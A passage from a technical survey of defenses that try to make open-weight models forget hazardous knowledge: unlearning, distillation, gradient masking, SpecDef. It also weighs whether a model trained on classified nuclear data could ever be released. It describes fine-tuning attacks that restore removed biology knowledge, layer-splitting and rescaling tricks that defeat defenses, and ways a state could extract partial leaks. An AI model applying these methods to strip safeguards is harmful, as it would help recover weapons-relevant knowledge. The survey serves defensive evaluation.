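The same experiment suggests a defense. The developer unlearns the hazardous material by any ordinary method, then trains a fresh model to copy the unlearned one, which is called distillation. The fresh model, or student, is trained only on the predictions of the unlearned model, its teacher, so it has no obvious way to acquire knowledge that remains in the teacher's weights but doesn't affect those predictions. Distillation slowed relearning with all three unlearning methods that Lee and colleagues tried, in some cases almost to the pace of a filtered model. The weakest result came from using RMU to remove multiplication and division from a model trained on arithmetic. That teacher solved only 62 percent of the permitted problems and still solved 6.8 percent of the forbidden ones, an ability that a student can inherit.

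Training a fresh model costs a great deal, so they also tried starting from a damaged copy of the unlearned one:

$$\theta_{\text{start}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}} + \alpha\beta N$$

N is a set of random weights, α sets how much of the old model to replace, and β sets the strength of the noise. Distillation then repairs the copy until it has at least 95 percent of the teacher's ability on the material to be kept. Lee and colleagues call this method UNDO. Damaging the copy more made it more resistant to relearning, but the repair took longer. At its strongest setting, UNDO matched a filtered model on the language and arithmetic tasks with 60 to 80 percent of the computation, and it needed labels for only 0.01 percent of the training data.

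The results on hazardous knowledge were weaker. Lee and colleagues applied UNDO to Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about two billion weights, and tested it with seven fine-tuning attacks. It resisted relearning of WMDP material better than unlearning alone, but general knowledge fell by about 5 percent, and other methods offered a similar trade-off between the two. The researchers blame the short repair, which used text amounting to 0.015 percent of the original training data. The damage was also mild. They set α to 0.25 and β to zero, which multiplies every weight by 0.75 and adds no noise. Dividing by 0.75 reverses this, so if the procedure removed any knowledge, the repair training must have done it.

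### Confining knowledge to weights that can be deleted

Another approach lets the model learn the hazardous material but controls where in the network it ends up. Alex Cloud and colleagues set out the idea in *Gradient Routing* (2024). During training, the developer masks some of the gradients from hazardous text so that this text changes only a designated part of the network, then deletes that part before release.

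Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, refined this into selective gradient masking. They reserve a small share of each layer for the hazardous subject and sort the training text into three groups:

- Text labeled hazardous changes only the reserved weights.
- Text labeled harmless passes through the network with the reserved weights set to zero, so the rest of the model learns to work without them.
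- Unlabeled text trains the whole model in the ordinary way.

Labeling errors are the main reason to prefer gradient masking to filtering. According to Shilov and colleagues, the biology filter in *Deep Ignorance* caught 98 percent of hazardous documents, but only 44 percent of what it flagged was hazardous. A missed document does less harm in gradient masking because, once the reserved weights have specialized in a subject, unlabeled text on that subject mostly changes those weights too. The researchers tested this on a 64-million-weight model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, where Spanish was the material to remove. They left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabeled. After they deleted the reserved weights, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model that had seen 965,000 tokens of it, less than 1 percent of the unlabeled amount.

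In a more realistic test, the researchers trained a 254-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia, with biology as the subject to remove. They then fine-tuned it on an even mix of biology and other articles until it predicted biology text as well as a model trained on unfiltered data.

| Wikipedia model, biology removed by | Steps to recovery | Biology tokens used |
|---|---|---|
| RMU after training | 50 | 13 million |
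| Filtering out biology | 325 | 85 million |
| Filtering out biology, medicine, chemistry and environment | 350 | 92 million |
| Selective gradient masking | 350 | 92 million |

Judged against filtered models, RMU had left most of the knowledge in place, while masking had left little. Masking's resistance to relearning may have come partly from weakening the model overall, since masking slowed the learning of everything else by about 5 percent. When Shilov and colleagues compared the masked model with filtered models that were equally weak because their training had been stopped early, the recovery curves converged toward the end. These models were too small to answer WMDP questions, so all the results measure how well they predicted text.

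*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to models of up to five billion weights. Two of the researchers had worked on selective gradient masking, so this was not an independent test. Their method, GRAM, adds a small removable module to every layer for each sensitive subject. One of the four subjects was nuclear physics, with text from arXiv and the public research repository of the US Department of Energy. Experiments on anything close to nuclear weapons knowledge are rare, although the papers used here are all unclassified. With a module deleted, the model predicted text on that subject about as poorly as a model trained without such text. It also resisted a small fine-tuning attack of about half a million tokens better than a model treated with ordinary unlearning.

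In the main experiment, half the batches of sensitive text also changed the shared weights. This helps the full model learn the subject but leaves traces outside the module, which is a concern for anyone who needs to keep the material secret. A simpler method in the same comparison avoids this problem. The developer trains a model on general text, freezes it, and trains LoRA adapters, the small corrections described earlier, on all the sensitive text. Deleting an adapter leaves exactly the weights that existed before the sensitive text was introduced. This method did about as well as GRAM on most measures, but GRAM did better when several modules were in use at once or many labels were missing.

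All of these methods must be in place when the sensitive training starts. But Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, tried to move knowledge into removable parts of a finished model. They used mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer has many small subnetworks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. Their method, REX, adds eight experts to each layer, trains the model to send hazardous text to them, removes them, and then applies RMU to what remains. On Qwen3.5, a 35-billion-weight model, the WMDP biology score fell from 83.2 to 32.4 percent.

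After fine-tuning on 250 million tokens of general instructions, the REX model scored 42.8 percent, while a model treated with RMU alone had risen from 44.1 to 78.3 percent. But Jin and colleagues ran that fine-tuning with the removable experts still attached and cut them out afterward. Someone who downloads the public weights doesn't have those experts, so any fine-tuning would change the remaining weights. The experiment shows that a developer can keep improving a model without bringing the knowledge back, but not whether an attacker could restore it.

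There is also reason to suspect that the knowledge was hidden rather than erased. On another model, Intern-S2, removing the experts lowered the biology score only from 79.4 to 64.3 percent. The RMU cleanup then lowered it to 29.6 percent, so most of the drop came from a method that earlier attacks had reversed with a few examples.

### Slower to learn than a model that never knew

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) trained models that relearn even more slowly than filtered models, which might make them seem safer. They again used medicine as a stand-in for hazardous knowledge. They filtered out the fifth of the training text that was most medical, then took a step of gradient ascent on some of the removed documents once every 50 training steps. Gradient ascent does a lot of damage to finished models, but here the ordinary training between these steps repaired most of it.

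They measured how much text from medical papers an attacker needed to bring each model's loss on such papers to the unfiltered model's level. All the models in the table had the same document filter, except the token-filtered ones.

| Millions of tokens needed, by model size | 113 million weights | 224 million | 521 million | 1.03 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
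| Document filtering, then RMU | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| Token filtering | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| Document filtering with gradient ascent | 0.39 | 0.47 | 1.58 | 2.09 |

At the largest model size, gradient ascent during training multiplied the attacker's work by 20, but the attack was still tiny in absolute terms. When Glarou and Jaggi continued the attack to 0.08 percent of the original training, or about 16 million tokens, gradient ascent lost its advantage over token filtering on medical questions.

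The most surprising result is in the first row, where the largest filtered model caught up with the unfiltered model after about 100,000 tokens, even though the unfiltered model had trained on some four billion tokens of the kind of text the filter removed. So little text can't contain much of the removed medical knowledge. Most likely the filtered model was learning how medical papers are written, which improves its predictions without teaching it many facts. In the Wikipedia experiment, where the removed and retained articles shared a style, filtered models needed hundreds of times as much text. Loss can therefore be a poor measure of how many facts a model has recovered, and it is safest to compare models only within one experiment.

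A model that is more resistant to relearning can also be a worse choice for secrecy. The filtered model in the first row never trained on the removed documents, so its weights can't depend on what only those documents contained. The more resistant model in the last row did train on some of them, though only by gradient ascent, so its weights depend on their content and, by Deeb and Roger's definition, may hold information about it. A laboratory that used this method on classified documents would be exposing its model to their contents to make the model harder to teach.

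## Ten defenses under one attack, and a mathematical limit, 2026

Most of the resistance figures so far are hard to compare because each defense's developers chose the attacks. In February 2026, a team led by Domenic Rosati, RepNoise's lead developer, ran one attack against ten earlier defenses. Their paper, *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, also presents a new defense and proves that an attacker who understands that defense can undo it.

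### Plain fine-tuning at several learning rates

The team split the WMDP biology questions into 1,020 for training and 255 for testing. They fine-tuned every weight of each model on the training questions, six at a time, for up to 510 steps, or three passes. They stopped a run once the model scored above 60 percent on the test questions, or once its perplexity on ordinary text doubled, at which point they considered the model broken. They ran each attack with three random seeds. To avoid disputes over faulty copies, they attacked only models that the defenses' developers or earlier testers had already published.

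Nine of the defended models are versions of Llama 3, and the tenth is the strongly filtered model from *Deep Ignorance*. SimNPO is a simplified form of NPO. The table gives the average number of steps needed to reach 60 percent at three of the five learning rates.

| | Score before attack (percent) | Steps at rate 0.000001 | Steps at rate 0.00001 | Steps at rate 0.00003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended Llama 3 | 48 | 93 | 20 | 10 |
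| ELM | 20 | 120 | 23 | 20 |
| RMU | 26 | not reached | 30 | 23 |
| RR | 25 | 300 | 23 | 23 |
| SimNPO | 34 | not reached | 40 | 30 |
| RepNoise | 33 | not reached | 30 | 33 |
| NPO | 28 | not reached | 40 | 46 |
| Gradient difference | 23 | not reached | 70 | 50 |
| NPO-SAM | 28 | not reached | 43 | 63 |
| TAR | 29 | not reached | 66 | 66 |
| Data filtering | 41 | not reported | not reached | 126 |

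At the lowest learning rate, seven of the nine defended Llama models were still below 60 percent after 510 steps, and TAR had barely risen, reaching 31 percent. A tester who tried only that rate would have reported seven working defenses. At the highest rate, all nine failed in an average of 66 steps, or fewer than 400 quiz questions. The fastest runs ended within the first 51 steps, while the learning rate was still warming up to its full value.

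### What the 60 percent mark measures

The undefended model has no hidden knowledge to recover, yet it starts at 48 percent and must gain 12 points to reach 60. Reaching 60 percent therefore reflects both recovered knowledge and new learning, either of biology or of how to take the quiz. The undefended model needed only 10 steps, or 60 questions, which is too few to teach much virology. Che and colleagues had measured about 70 percent for an undefended Llama 3 on WMDP biology, so this model probably knew many of the answers already and learned how to give them in the expected form. Deeb and Roger also found that some WMDP questions overlap, so training on four-fifths of them can reveal answers to the rest.

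A more informative measure is how many more steps a defended model takes than the undefended one. The RMU model began 22 points behind and needed 13 more steps, or 78 questions, to reach the same score. Those 22 points are about 280 answers on the full biology test. Even allowing for overlap, the model could hardly have learned so many from 78 questions, so most of the knowledge must already have been in its weights. TAR did best among the Llama models, but it added only 56 steps to the attack.

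The filtered model is harder to judge because the table omits its unfiltered counterpart, which would be the fair comparison. Its starting score of 41 percent isn't evidence of hazardous knowledge, since always picking the longest answer scores higher. Rosati's team also found that the model's resistance depended on batch size. At a learning rate of 0.00001, where the standard attack had failed, much larger batches raised its score past 60 percent in about 200 steps. They suspect that filtering leaves the model with noisy gradients on this material, which larger batches average out. But larger batches also include more questions in each step, so the attacker may have taught the model more.

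### Making the loss too steep to train on

The team's own defense, Spectral Deformation (SpecDef), exploits a limit on how large a training step can be. Suppose the loss depends on a single weight w as ½hw², where h is the curvature and the best value of w is zero. One step of gradient descent gives

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta h w = (1 - \eta h)\,w$$

If ηh is more than 2, each step overshoots and lands farther from zero on the other side. At a learning rate of 0.00003 and a curvature of 100,000, each step multiplies w by −2, so after ten steps w is 1,024 times as far from zero as it began. A lower rate would prevent this, but in these experiments language models learned almost nothing below a rate of 0.000001.

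SpecDef raises the curvature by increasing singular values of the weight matrices, which measure how strongly a matrix stretches vectors in different directions. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* proves a lower bound on the largest curvature, and this bound grows in proportion to the largest singular value of a chosen matrix. The bound is weak if the neighboring parts of the network do not line up with the direction the matrix stretches most. In small test networks, raising one matrix's largest singular value from 1 to 1,000 raised the largest curvature from about 1.5 to 580 on average.

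To see how this can leave the outputs alone, take a tiny network that computes abx from an input x. It gives the same output with a = 0.0001 and b = 10,000 as with a = b = 1. But if training adds 0.00003 to a, the output now changes by 0.3x instead of 0.00003x. SpecDef does the same to a full weight matrix W = UΣVᵀ, where Σ holds the singular values and U and V hold the directions:

$$W = \left(U \Sigma \tilde{\Sigma}^{-1} U^{\top}\right)\left(U \tilde{\Sigma} V^{\top}\right)$$

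The matrix on the right is W with its 25 largest singular values multiplied by a number α, and it replaces W. The matrix on the left is an extra layer that shrinks the result by the same factor. The team did this to five randomly chosen layers. The procedure needs no training or hazardous text, and it took under 15 seconds for ten layers of a 20-billion-weight OpenAI model.

They applied SpecDef to the ELM model, which had already unlearned the hazardous biology. Before any attack, SpecDef changed the model's MMLU score by less than a point, even with α at a billion. With α at 10,000, every attack at all five learning rates broke the model within about 20 steps, and its WMDP score stayed near or below the level of guessing. Smaller values protected less. With α at 1,000 and the lowest learning rate, the attacked model averaged 42 percent and some runs did not break. The team also tried three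 optimizers that adjust their steps to the curvature. The best of them, Muon, broke the model in every run once α reached 100,000.

All of these results count a broken model as a success for the defense, though the attacker still has the original file. SpecDef also blocks harmless fine-tuning. ELM did the unlearning, while SpecDef removes no knowledge and only makes the resulting model hard to train.

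### Undoing it with extra layers

Rosati's team acknowledge that an attacker who spots the inserted layer can multiply it by its neighbor to recover the original matrix, without any training. A more careful defender might disguise the change, so the team asked whether any defense of this kind could work.

Their theorem concerns a network that alternates n weight matrices with simple functions applied to each number separately. Let M be the largest singular value of any of the matrices. By adding at most (k − 1)n linear layers, an attacker can rewrite the network so that its output is the same and

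$$\max_i \sigma_1(W_i) \le M^{1/k}$$

where σ₁ is a matrix's largest singular value. Suppose M is 10,000 and the attacker doubles the number of layers, so k is 2. The attacker splits each matrix into two, and if one of the pair stretches by r, the other must stretch by 10,000/r. The larger of these two numbers is smallest when they are equal, at r = 100. The largest singular value therefore falls from 10,000 to 100. With four layers in place of each original one, it falls to 10.

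A second theorem is meant to show that a defender who wants to raise the curvature without limit and keep the outputs the same must use the weight matrices, where the attacker can reverse the change. It assumes that the inputs have a limited size and that the functions between the matrices have slopes and second derivatives no larger than about 1. Under these conditions, every other part of the network can contribute only a limited factor to the curvature. The team argue that ordinary transformers, the design behind current language models, satisfy the conditions closely enough for the theorem to apply.

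The theorem guarantees smaller singular values but not that training will work again, so they tested training separately. They deformed one layer of the ELM model and attacked it at a learning rate of 0.00003. One added layer was enough to undo an α of 100,000, two undid a million, and three undid a billion. These results fit the formula well. The stretching left in each layer was about 316, 100 and 178 in the three successes. With one layer fewer against an α of a million or a billion, it was 1,000, and the model broke. The defender therefore loses nothing by multiplying α by a thousand, but the attacker needs only about one more layer to undo it.

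Undoing the defense takes more memory and time when the defender deforms every layer, because moderate stretching in many layers compounds. On a model with 360 million weights, which SpecDef had already more than doubled in size, the attacker needed about four times as many weights to undo an α of 100,000 and ten times as many for 10 million. At the higher setting, memory use rose from 1.6 to 9.3 gigabytes and each training step took 7.5 seconds instead of 2.7. That would be expensive for a large model, but Rosati's team do not expect the expense to stop a state that wants weapons. Because the added layers have no other functions between them, the attacker can also multiply them together after training to shrink the model again.

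### Which defenses the theorem covers

The theorem applies to defenses that slow fine-tuning by raising the curvature through large singular values. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* claims in its main text that any method built to maximize an attacker's training time is open to this attack, but its appendix supports a narrower claim. Llama 3 models protected by the earlier defenses had singular values much like the undefended model's, with none above about 15. Those defenses appear to work by making the loss locally flat, so splitting their layers would gain an attacker nothing. They failed because a higher learning rate was enough to overcome them.

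The team also turned SpecDef into an attack on the flat defenses by applying it to 20 layers with α set to only 10. The RMU model, which had not reached 60 percent in 510 steps, reached it in 23, and RepNoise took 26. But the same change cut the undefended model from 100 steps to 20, so much of the effect is probably the same as using a higher learning rate.

The theorem applies only partly to BECON, which came out later in the year. BECON's condition-number terms may raise the largest curvature, but its plateau term shrinks the gradients, and the theorem does not cover small gradients. The theorem also does not apply to data filtering or to unlearning that actually removes a fact, because rearranging the weights cannot recover information they do not contain.

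### Rescaling the filtered model

A filtered model can still look more resistant than it is when resistance is measured by the number of steps an attacker needs. In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) rescaled the models from *Deep Ignorance*. Transformers compute how much to draw on each earlier token by multiplying the outputs of two matrices, called query and key. Multiplying one matrix by 8 and dividing the other by 8 leaves the product, and therefore the model's output, unchanged, but it changes how fast each matrix changes during training. An attacker can do this without extra data or training.

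| After 293 steps of training on WMDP biology questions | Training questions (percent) | Held-out questions (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered model, original scale | 68.9 | 60.0 |
| Unfiltered model, rescaled to learn slowly | 61.5 | 42.7 |
| Filtered model, original scale | 58.5 | 45.3 |
| Filtered model, rescaled to learn quickly | 69.3 | 54.0 |

The table does not fully support the conclusion by Rosati and colleagues that the tamper resistance reported for filtering is an artifact of how the model's weights were scaled. The rescaled filtered model caught up on the training questions, which it could memorize, but remained six points behind on the held-out ones. The comparison also applies the faster scaling only to the filtered model. With three runs per model and results that varied by several points, the true gap could be larger or smaller. The experiment does show that a step count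 measured at one scaling does not guarantee tamper resistance, since an attacker can easily change the scaling.

They support this with two very small models. In one, the attacker's target answer y equals the input x, which is always 1 or −1. The released model outputs ax with a = 0, so its outputs carry no information about y. The attacker's loss is ½(a − 1)², and one gradient step with a learning rate of 1 moves a from 0 to 1, which makes every answer correct. A model whose outputs carry no information about the answer can therefore still learn it in a single step. Nothing leaked from the model here, because the answer came from the attacker's data.

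The other example runs the opposite way. A model with one weight, starting at zero, trains once on a secret Y, which is either 1 or −1, and then on m harmless examples whose correct answer is zero. Its weight ends up as

$$\theta = \eta(1-\eta)^m\, Y$$

With a learning rate of 0.1 and 100 harmless examples, the weight is about 0.0000027 or −0.0000027. The model's output is practically zero either way, but the sign of the weight still reveals the secret. In a real model, rounding or other training noise might erase a value this small, but further harmless training alone does not guarantee that.

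### Toward a standard test

Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TAMPERTEST*, a workshop paper at ICLR, proposed a common test for any open model. It fine-tunes the model for 500 steps with each of four attacks adapted from the TAR experiments and checks it every 100 steps. The result is a single number, the tamper resistance integral:

$$\text{TRI} = \int_0^1 S(t)\,C(t)\,dt$$

S is the share of WMDP biology questions the model gets wrong, C is its average score on three tests of general ability, and t is the fraction of the attack completed. Multiplying S by C gives a low score to a model that is safe but useless. A model that always guessed at random on biology and scored 70 percent on the general tests would get about 0.53.

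Microsoft's small Phi-3 ranked first of eleven models with 0.358, although it has no special defense against tampering. A Llama 3 with latent adversarial training, which trains a model while disturbing its activations, scored 0.321. An undefended Llama 3.1 scored 0.316, RR scored 0.297, and TAR came last with 0.145. Dahlgren and Muhamed give TAR 0.161 in their text, which would still place it last. TAR's average general ability during the attacks was 14 percent, worse than guessing on a four-choice test, so it must often have failed to give a usable answer.

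A shared procedure is useful, but the score has weaknesses as a guide to releasing weights. A model that knows little biology scores well, whether a defense removed the knowledge or the model never had it. With only 100 questions per test, the gap between 0.321 and 0.316 is too small to be meaningful. All the main attacks also used a single learning rate, a practice the February comparison had shown to be risky. And because the score is an average over the attack, resisting for 400 steps improves a model's score even if the attack then recovers all the hazardous knowledge.

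Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues tested what happens when an attacker keeps fine-tuning in *A Few Steps Further* (May 2026). They applied six defenses to four models, including a version of NPO-SAM adapted to harmful requests, and fine-tuned each model for 3,375 steps at three learning rates. In all 72 defended runs, the model ended up more harmful than it was before the attack. On Llama 3.1 at the highest rate, the six defended models finished with harmfulness scores between 0.515 and 0.527 on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.528 for the undefended model. With the VAA defense, Zephyr-7B's harmfulness never rose above 0.069, but that model had lost much of its general ability before the attack began. Zloczower and colleagues measured willingness to answer harmful requests, not knowledge of specific facts, and ran each attack once.

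Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) found in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* that safeguards built to resist fine-tuning also failed against simpler attacks that didn't use fine-tuning.

In September, *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) tested hazardous knowledge itself, applying one relearning attack with a fixed budget to unlearned versions of four models. On three of the models, the methods that had looked best before the attack let the most knowledge return. Versions that unlearning had barely changed regained almost nothing because they had lost almost nothing. Some versions that unlearning had badly damaged also regained little.

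*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, published in August 2026, reports that the best tamper resistance outside testers have confirmed is several hundred steps of fine-tuning. Developers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of examples. Nguyen and colleagues published BECON in November, too late to be included in any of these comparisons.

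## What the evidence can say about weights trained on classified nuclear data

Researchers have tested the defenses described so far on unclassified knowledge, mostly in models with eight billion weights or fewer. A declassification decision would concern a model trained on classified data, and it is unclear whether any large model of that kind exists. US officials have said a good deal about running AI models on classified weapons computers, but much less about training them there.

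### Running a model on secrets and training one on them

Commercial models have run on the weapons laboratories' classified networks since 2025. That August, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that OpenAI's o3 was running on Venado, a supercomputer on a classified network. In *This Is Not Your Father's Nuclear Flight Test Vehicle*, Brandon Williams (2026), the head of the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), describes how the laboratories used a commercial frontier model to design a vehicle that measures the conditions a weapon would meet on the way to its target. The model runs on classified computers with no connection to outside networks. Vincent (2026) reports in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that the Pentagon also uses several companies' models on classified systems. Vincent calls some of the department's models "military-tuned",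 which could mean fine-tuning or just different settings.

Running a model does not change its weights. At Los Alamos, for example, a chatbot called Terrier searches more than two million documents on the classified network and answers with results from them (Bartman, 2026, *Fetching for knowledge*). The documents stay in a separate store, so someone who copied only the language model's weights would get none of them.

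The clearest public sign of training is a pilot project. Sandia Lab News' *Three national security laboratories, one AI model* (December 2025) describes a prototype called Chandler, which Sandia, Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore built by federated learning. Each laboratory trains a copy of the model on its own data, software averages the weights of the copies, and the next round starts from the average. If the three copies count equally, that is

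$$\theta_{\text{next}} = \tfrac{1}{3}\left(\theta_{\text{Sandia}} + \theta_{\text{Los Alamos}} + \theta_{\text{Livermore}}\right)$$

The laboratories exchange only the weights, with the aim to "share the model without sharing the data" (Carlson, 2026, *Federated LLM Training Across NNSA Labs*). The article does not make clear whether the prototype's training data were classified. Si Hammond, an NNSA program director, speaks of a future need to "train, and consistently retrain, AI models with our classified datasets".

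That aim assumes that the weights reveal less than the data would. If the assumption is wrong, the damage may be limited while the weights stay inside the three laboratories, but it could be much greater if the weights were made public. According to Sandia Lab News, researchers are still working to ensure that the model "will not memorize or replicate the shared data but still understand it". Under Deeb and Roger's definition of removal, a model that has learned anything specific from the data still contains information about them, even if it cannot recite them.

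Other announcements suggest preparation for more training. In June 2026, NNSA (2026) opened its first cloud system with enterprise authorization to process secret Restricted Data. The system will support the agency's part of the Genesis Mission, a White House program to apply AI to science. NNSA had earlier asked industry about classified AI development and preparing data for AI training. The Department of Energy promises "NNSA-tuned frontier reasoning models" in its April 2026 fact sheet, *Genesis Mission Models Team*, which does not specify the tuning data. *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that laboratory datasets are already being used in AI at all three sites, though the laboratories also hold plenty of unclassified data.

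The Pentagon separately plans to train copies of commercial models in accredited data centers. The Decoder reports that company staff would need clearances to see the data, and that the department would try the procedure on unclassified data first.

In these statements, officials neither report having trained a large model on Restricted Data nor propose releasing the weights of one. The laboratories could have trained one without announcing it.

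### An attacker with its own weapons program

The longest attack in the published tests on hazardous biology, against the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance*, took about 34 processor-hours. At three dollars an hour for a high-end graphics processor, a million dollars would buy about 10,000 times as much computing. A foreign government could spend that much on a single set of released weights, and could do so again when better methods became available.

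A government with nuclear weapons would also have better data than the attackers in most tests. It has its own designs and test results, and perhaps some American documents obtained by spying. Much like the attacker in retraining on T, it knows some of the unlearned facts and wants the others. A defense that holds against someone with only unclassified physics texts might therefore fail against such a government, which is the most important recipient to defend against.

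Such a government could also use a partial leak. Suppose a secret figure has 1,000 plausible values, and the weights narrow them to eight. The model's best guess may still be wrong, in which case an ordinary test would count the fact as forgotten. But the government could try all eight values in its own simulations and see which one fits.

The base model may also help an attacker. Carlson lists versions of Llama 3 as the base models for the laboratories' federated training, and anyone can download the originals. If a laboratory trained one of them on secrets, unlearned the secrets and released the result, an attacker could subtract the public weights from the released ones. The difference would contain everything the laboratory had changed. It might be very hard to interpret, but it would narrow the attacker's search.

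### What 28 failed attacks would prove

Tamirisa and colleagues first tested TAR's biology safeguard with 28 attacks. Some of these succeeded, but suppose that they had all failed. Suppose also that each attack was an independent random draw from all the attacks someone might try, and that a share p of those attacks would work. The chance of seeing n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest p that the result does not rule out at 95 percent confidence is the one that makes this chance 5 percent:

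$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

With 28 attacks, the probability that any one attempt succeeds could still be as high as 10 percent. At that rate, an attacker who made another 28 independent attempts would have a 95 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

| Independent random attacks, all failed | Highest success rate not ruled out (percent) |
|---|---|
| 9 | 28 |
| 28 | 10 |
| 100 | 3 |
| 300 | 1 |
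| 3,000 | 0.1 |

The first row is there because 20 of TAR's 28 attacks were variants of one another. If those 20 count as one, there were only nine distinct attacks, and nine failures would be consistent with a success rate as high as 28 percent.

Even the bottom row would not be very reassuring, because the calculation bounds how often a typical attack works, and the safety of a release depends on the best attack anyone will find. Real attackers don't choose at random. They read the paper, work out why the usual attacks fail, and design one that avoids the problem. Qi and colleagues did this against TAR by using a longer warmup, and a random sample of fine-tuning runs might have included very few with that schedule.

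### One secret among 157

Averages over attacks can be misleading, as TAR's results showed, and so can averages over facts. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger tested recovery on 157 facts at a time, so one recovered fact moves a score by at most 0.6 points. They averaged two runs on different facts, which makes 314 questions, and gave this bound on the chance error:

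$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{314}} \le 0.055$$

Here p is the share of correct answers. The error is largest, at 5.5 points, when p is one half, and is about 4.8 points near the guessing level of 25 percent. If retraining had fully restored 20 of the 314 facts and the model guessed the rest, the expected score would be just under 30 percent. Guessing alone could also produce that score, so a tester could reasonably report that retraining had restored nothing.

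That precision is enough to compare unlearning methods, as Deeb and Roger did, but a declassification reviewer would want to know which 20 facts those were.

A longer test of the same kind would make a single fact harder to detect. With 10,000 questions, the error near the guessing level falls to about 0.8 points, but one fact changes the score by only 0.01 points. Each fact's share of the score shrinks in proportion to the number of questions, which is faster than the error shrinks, because the error falls only with the square root of that number.

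It would be better to score each secret separately and to offer many more than four possible answers. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues did something like this in *The Secret Sharer* (2019), a study of accidental memorization. They planted random sequences in the training text, then ranked each planted sequence against all the others it might have been. Their measure, called exposure, is

$$\text{exposure} = \log_2 N - \log_2 r$$

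where N is the number of possible values and r is the rank the model gives to the true one. If a secret has 1,000 possible values, a model that ranks the right one first has an exposure of about 10 bits. If it ranks the right one eighth, the exposure is still about 7 bits, so the measure also registers the partial leaks that a multiple-choice test would miss.

A test with many possible answers can also detect rare successes. If each of 157 secrets had 1,000 equally likely values, guessing would get three or more exactly right only about 0.06 percent of the time. Three recovered secrets would therefore be strong evidence of a leak, while in a four-choice test they would be indistinguishable from lucky guesses. The test works best when the values are random. Because real design figures are not random, a tester would also need to compare the results with the guesses of a similar model that never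 saw the secrets.

### Weapons archives and larger models

Unlearning a weapons archive could be easier or harder than unlearning the biology papers used in most of the tests. It could be easier because the laboratory would have a list of the documents it added, and few of the secrets should also appear in the base model's training data. But the archive is enormous. Terrier's collection covers eight decades of work at Los Alamos and includes documents from Rocky Flats, the closed plant that made most of the plutonium cores for US weapons. The same figures presumably recur in many of those reports, which may make them easier to recover after unlearning, as repeated names were for Hu and colleagues.

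The laboratory would also have to decide what the model should forget. If it perfectly unlearned the whole archive, the model would know nothing from it, and the laboratory could have released the base model instead. To keep something useful, it would need to separate secret passages from harmless ones. Tiffany Clendenin, who manages Terrier, told Bartman that a person would need roughly 2,000 years just to catalogue and index the documents. Software would have to do most of the sorting, and it would make mistakes. Some older scanning tools misread the documents so often that Terrier's team had to scan them again.

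Facts about a physical object also constrain one another. The mass of a part follows from its dimensions and material, so an attacker could still calculate the mass even if the model had lost it. Retraining on T works only with facts that cannot be derived from one another, so it would leave out much of what an archive like this contains.

Model size may matter less for the laboratories' own experiments than it seems, because Carlson lists base models with 1, 8 and 70 billion weights, and most of the unlearning researchers used models with about 8 billion. The commercial models on classified networks are probably much larger than those the researchers used. Carlini and colleagues found in 2022 that larger models in the same family reproduce more of their training text word for word, which suggests that a frontier model would retain more of an archive. It would also be better at working out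 a missing fact from related facts. It might be able to work out some facts without training on the secret documents, so a tester would need to give the same task to the model from before that training.

### Whether secrets added late are easier to remove

The most hopeful evidence for a laboratory is that invented birthdays, which Deeb and Roger had added by fine-tuning, mostly did not come back after two of their three unlearning methods. Classified documents would also be added late, in a recorded training run on top of a finished model. If knowledge added late really is easier to remove, the failures on biology learned in pretraining may overstate how hard it would be to remove classified data.

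This result is limited evidence because it rests on one dataset, does not hold for RMU, and comes from a narrow search, with no learning rate above 0.0000032. The range is less narrow than it looks, since the optimizer was Lion, which usually needs lower rates than Adam. Still, the obvious next step is a wider search on the birthdays dataset, like the one that worked against RepNoise.

The birthday dataset is also a poor stand-in for a classified archive. It contains 785 birthdays, each unconnected to the others. An archive of two million documents averaging 1,000 tokens each would contain two billion tokens, and the same designs, people and materials would recur throughout. Training on that much connected text may embed knowledge in the weights about as deeply as pretraining does, even though it happens later.

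An experiment could separate the effect of when a model learns a fact from the effects of how often the fact appears and how closely it is linked to others. Researchers would write an archive about an invented machine, with each figure drawn at random from 1,000 possible values. Figures would appear 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 times, and some would be linked to many other facts while others stood alone. One model would train on the archive mixed into its pretraining data, a second in a long final stage of training, and a third in a short fine-tuning run. The researchers would then apply the same unlearning methods to all three.

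A separate team that did not know the missing figures would try to recover them from the models. It would get the unlearned weights, the weights from before training on the archive where those exist, half of the figures, and a budget for thousands of runs. For each figure it had not been given, the team would submit a ranked list of values. The researchers would run the same attacks on a model that had never seen the archive, and on one in which they had deliberately hidden the figures. If the team could not recover the hidden figures, its failure on the other models would mean little.

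If timing determines whether figures can be recovered, the figures added late should stay lost even if they had appeared 1,000 times. If the frequent and well-connected figures were about as easy to recover from the second model as from the first, we could infer little about a weapons archive from the birthday result. The experiment needs no secret data, so universities could run it. A laboratory could then repeat it inside a classified network with a real archive and a team of cleared attackers, since a result on an invented machine might not carry over.

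### What OpenAI's release study measured

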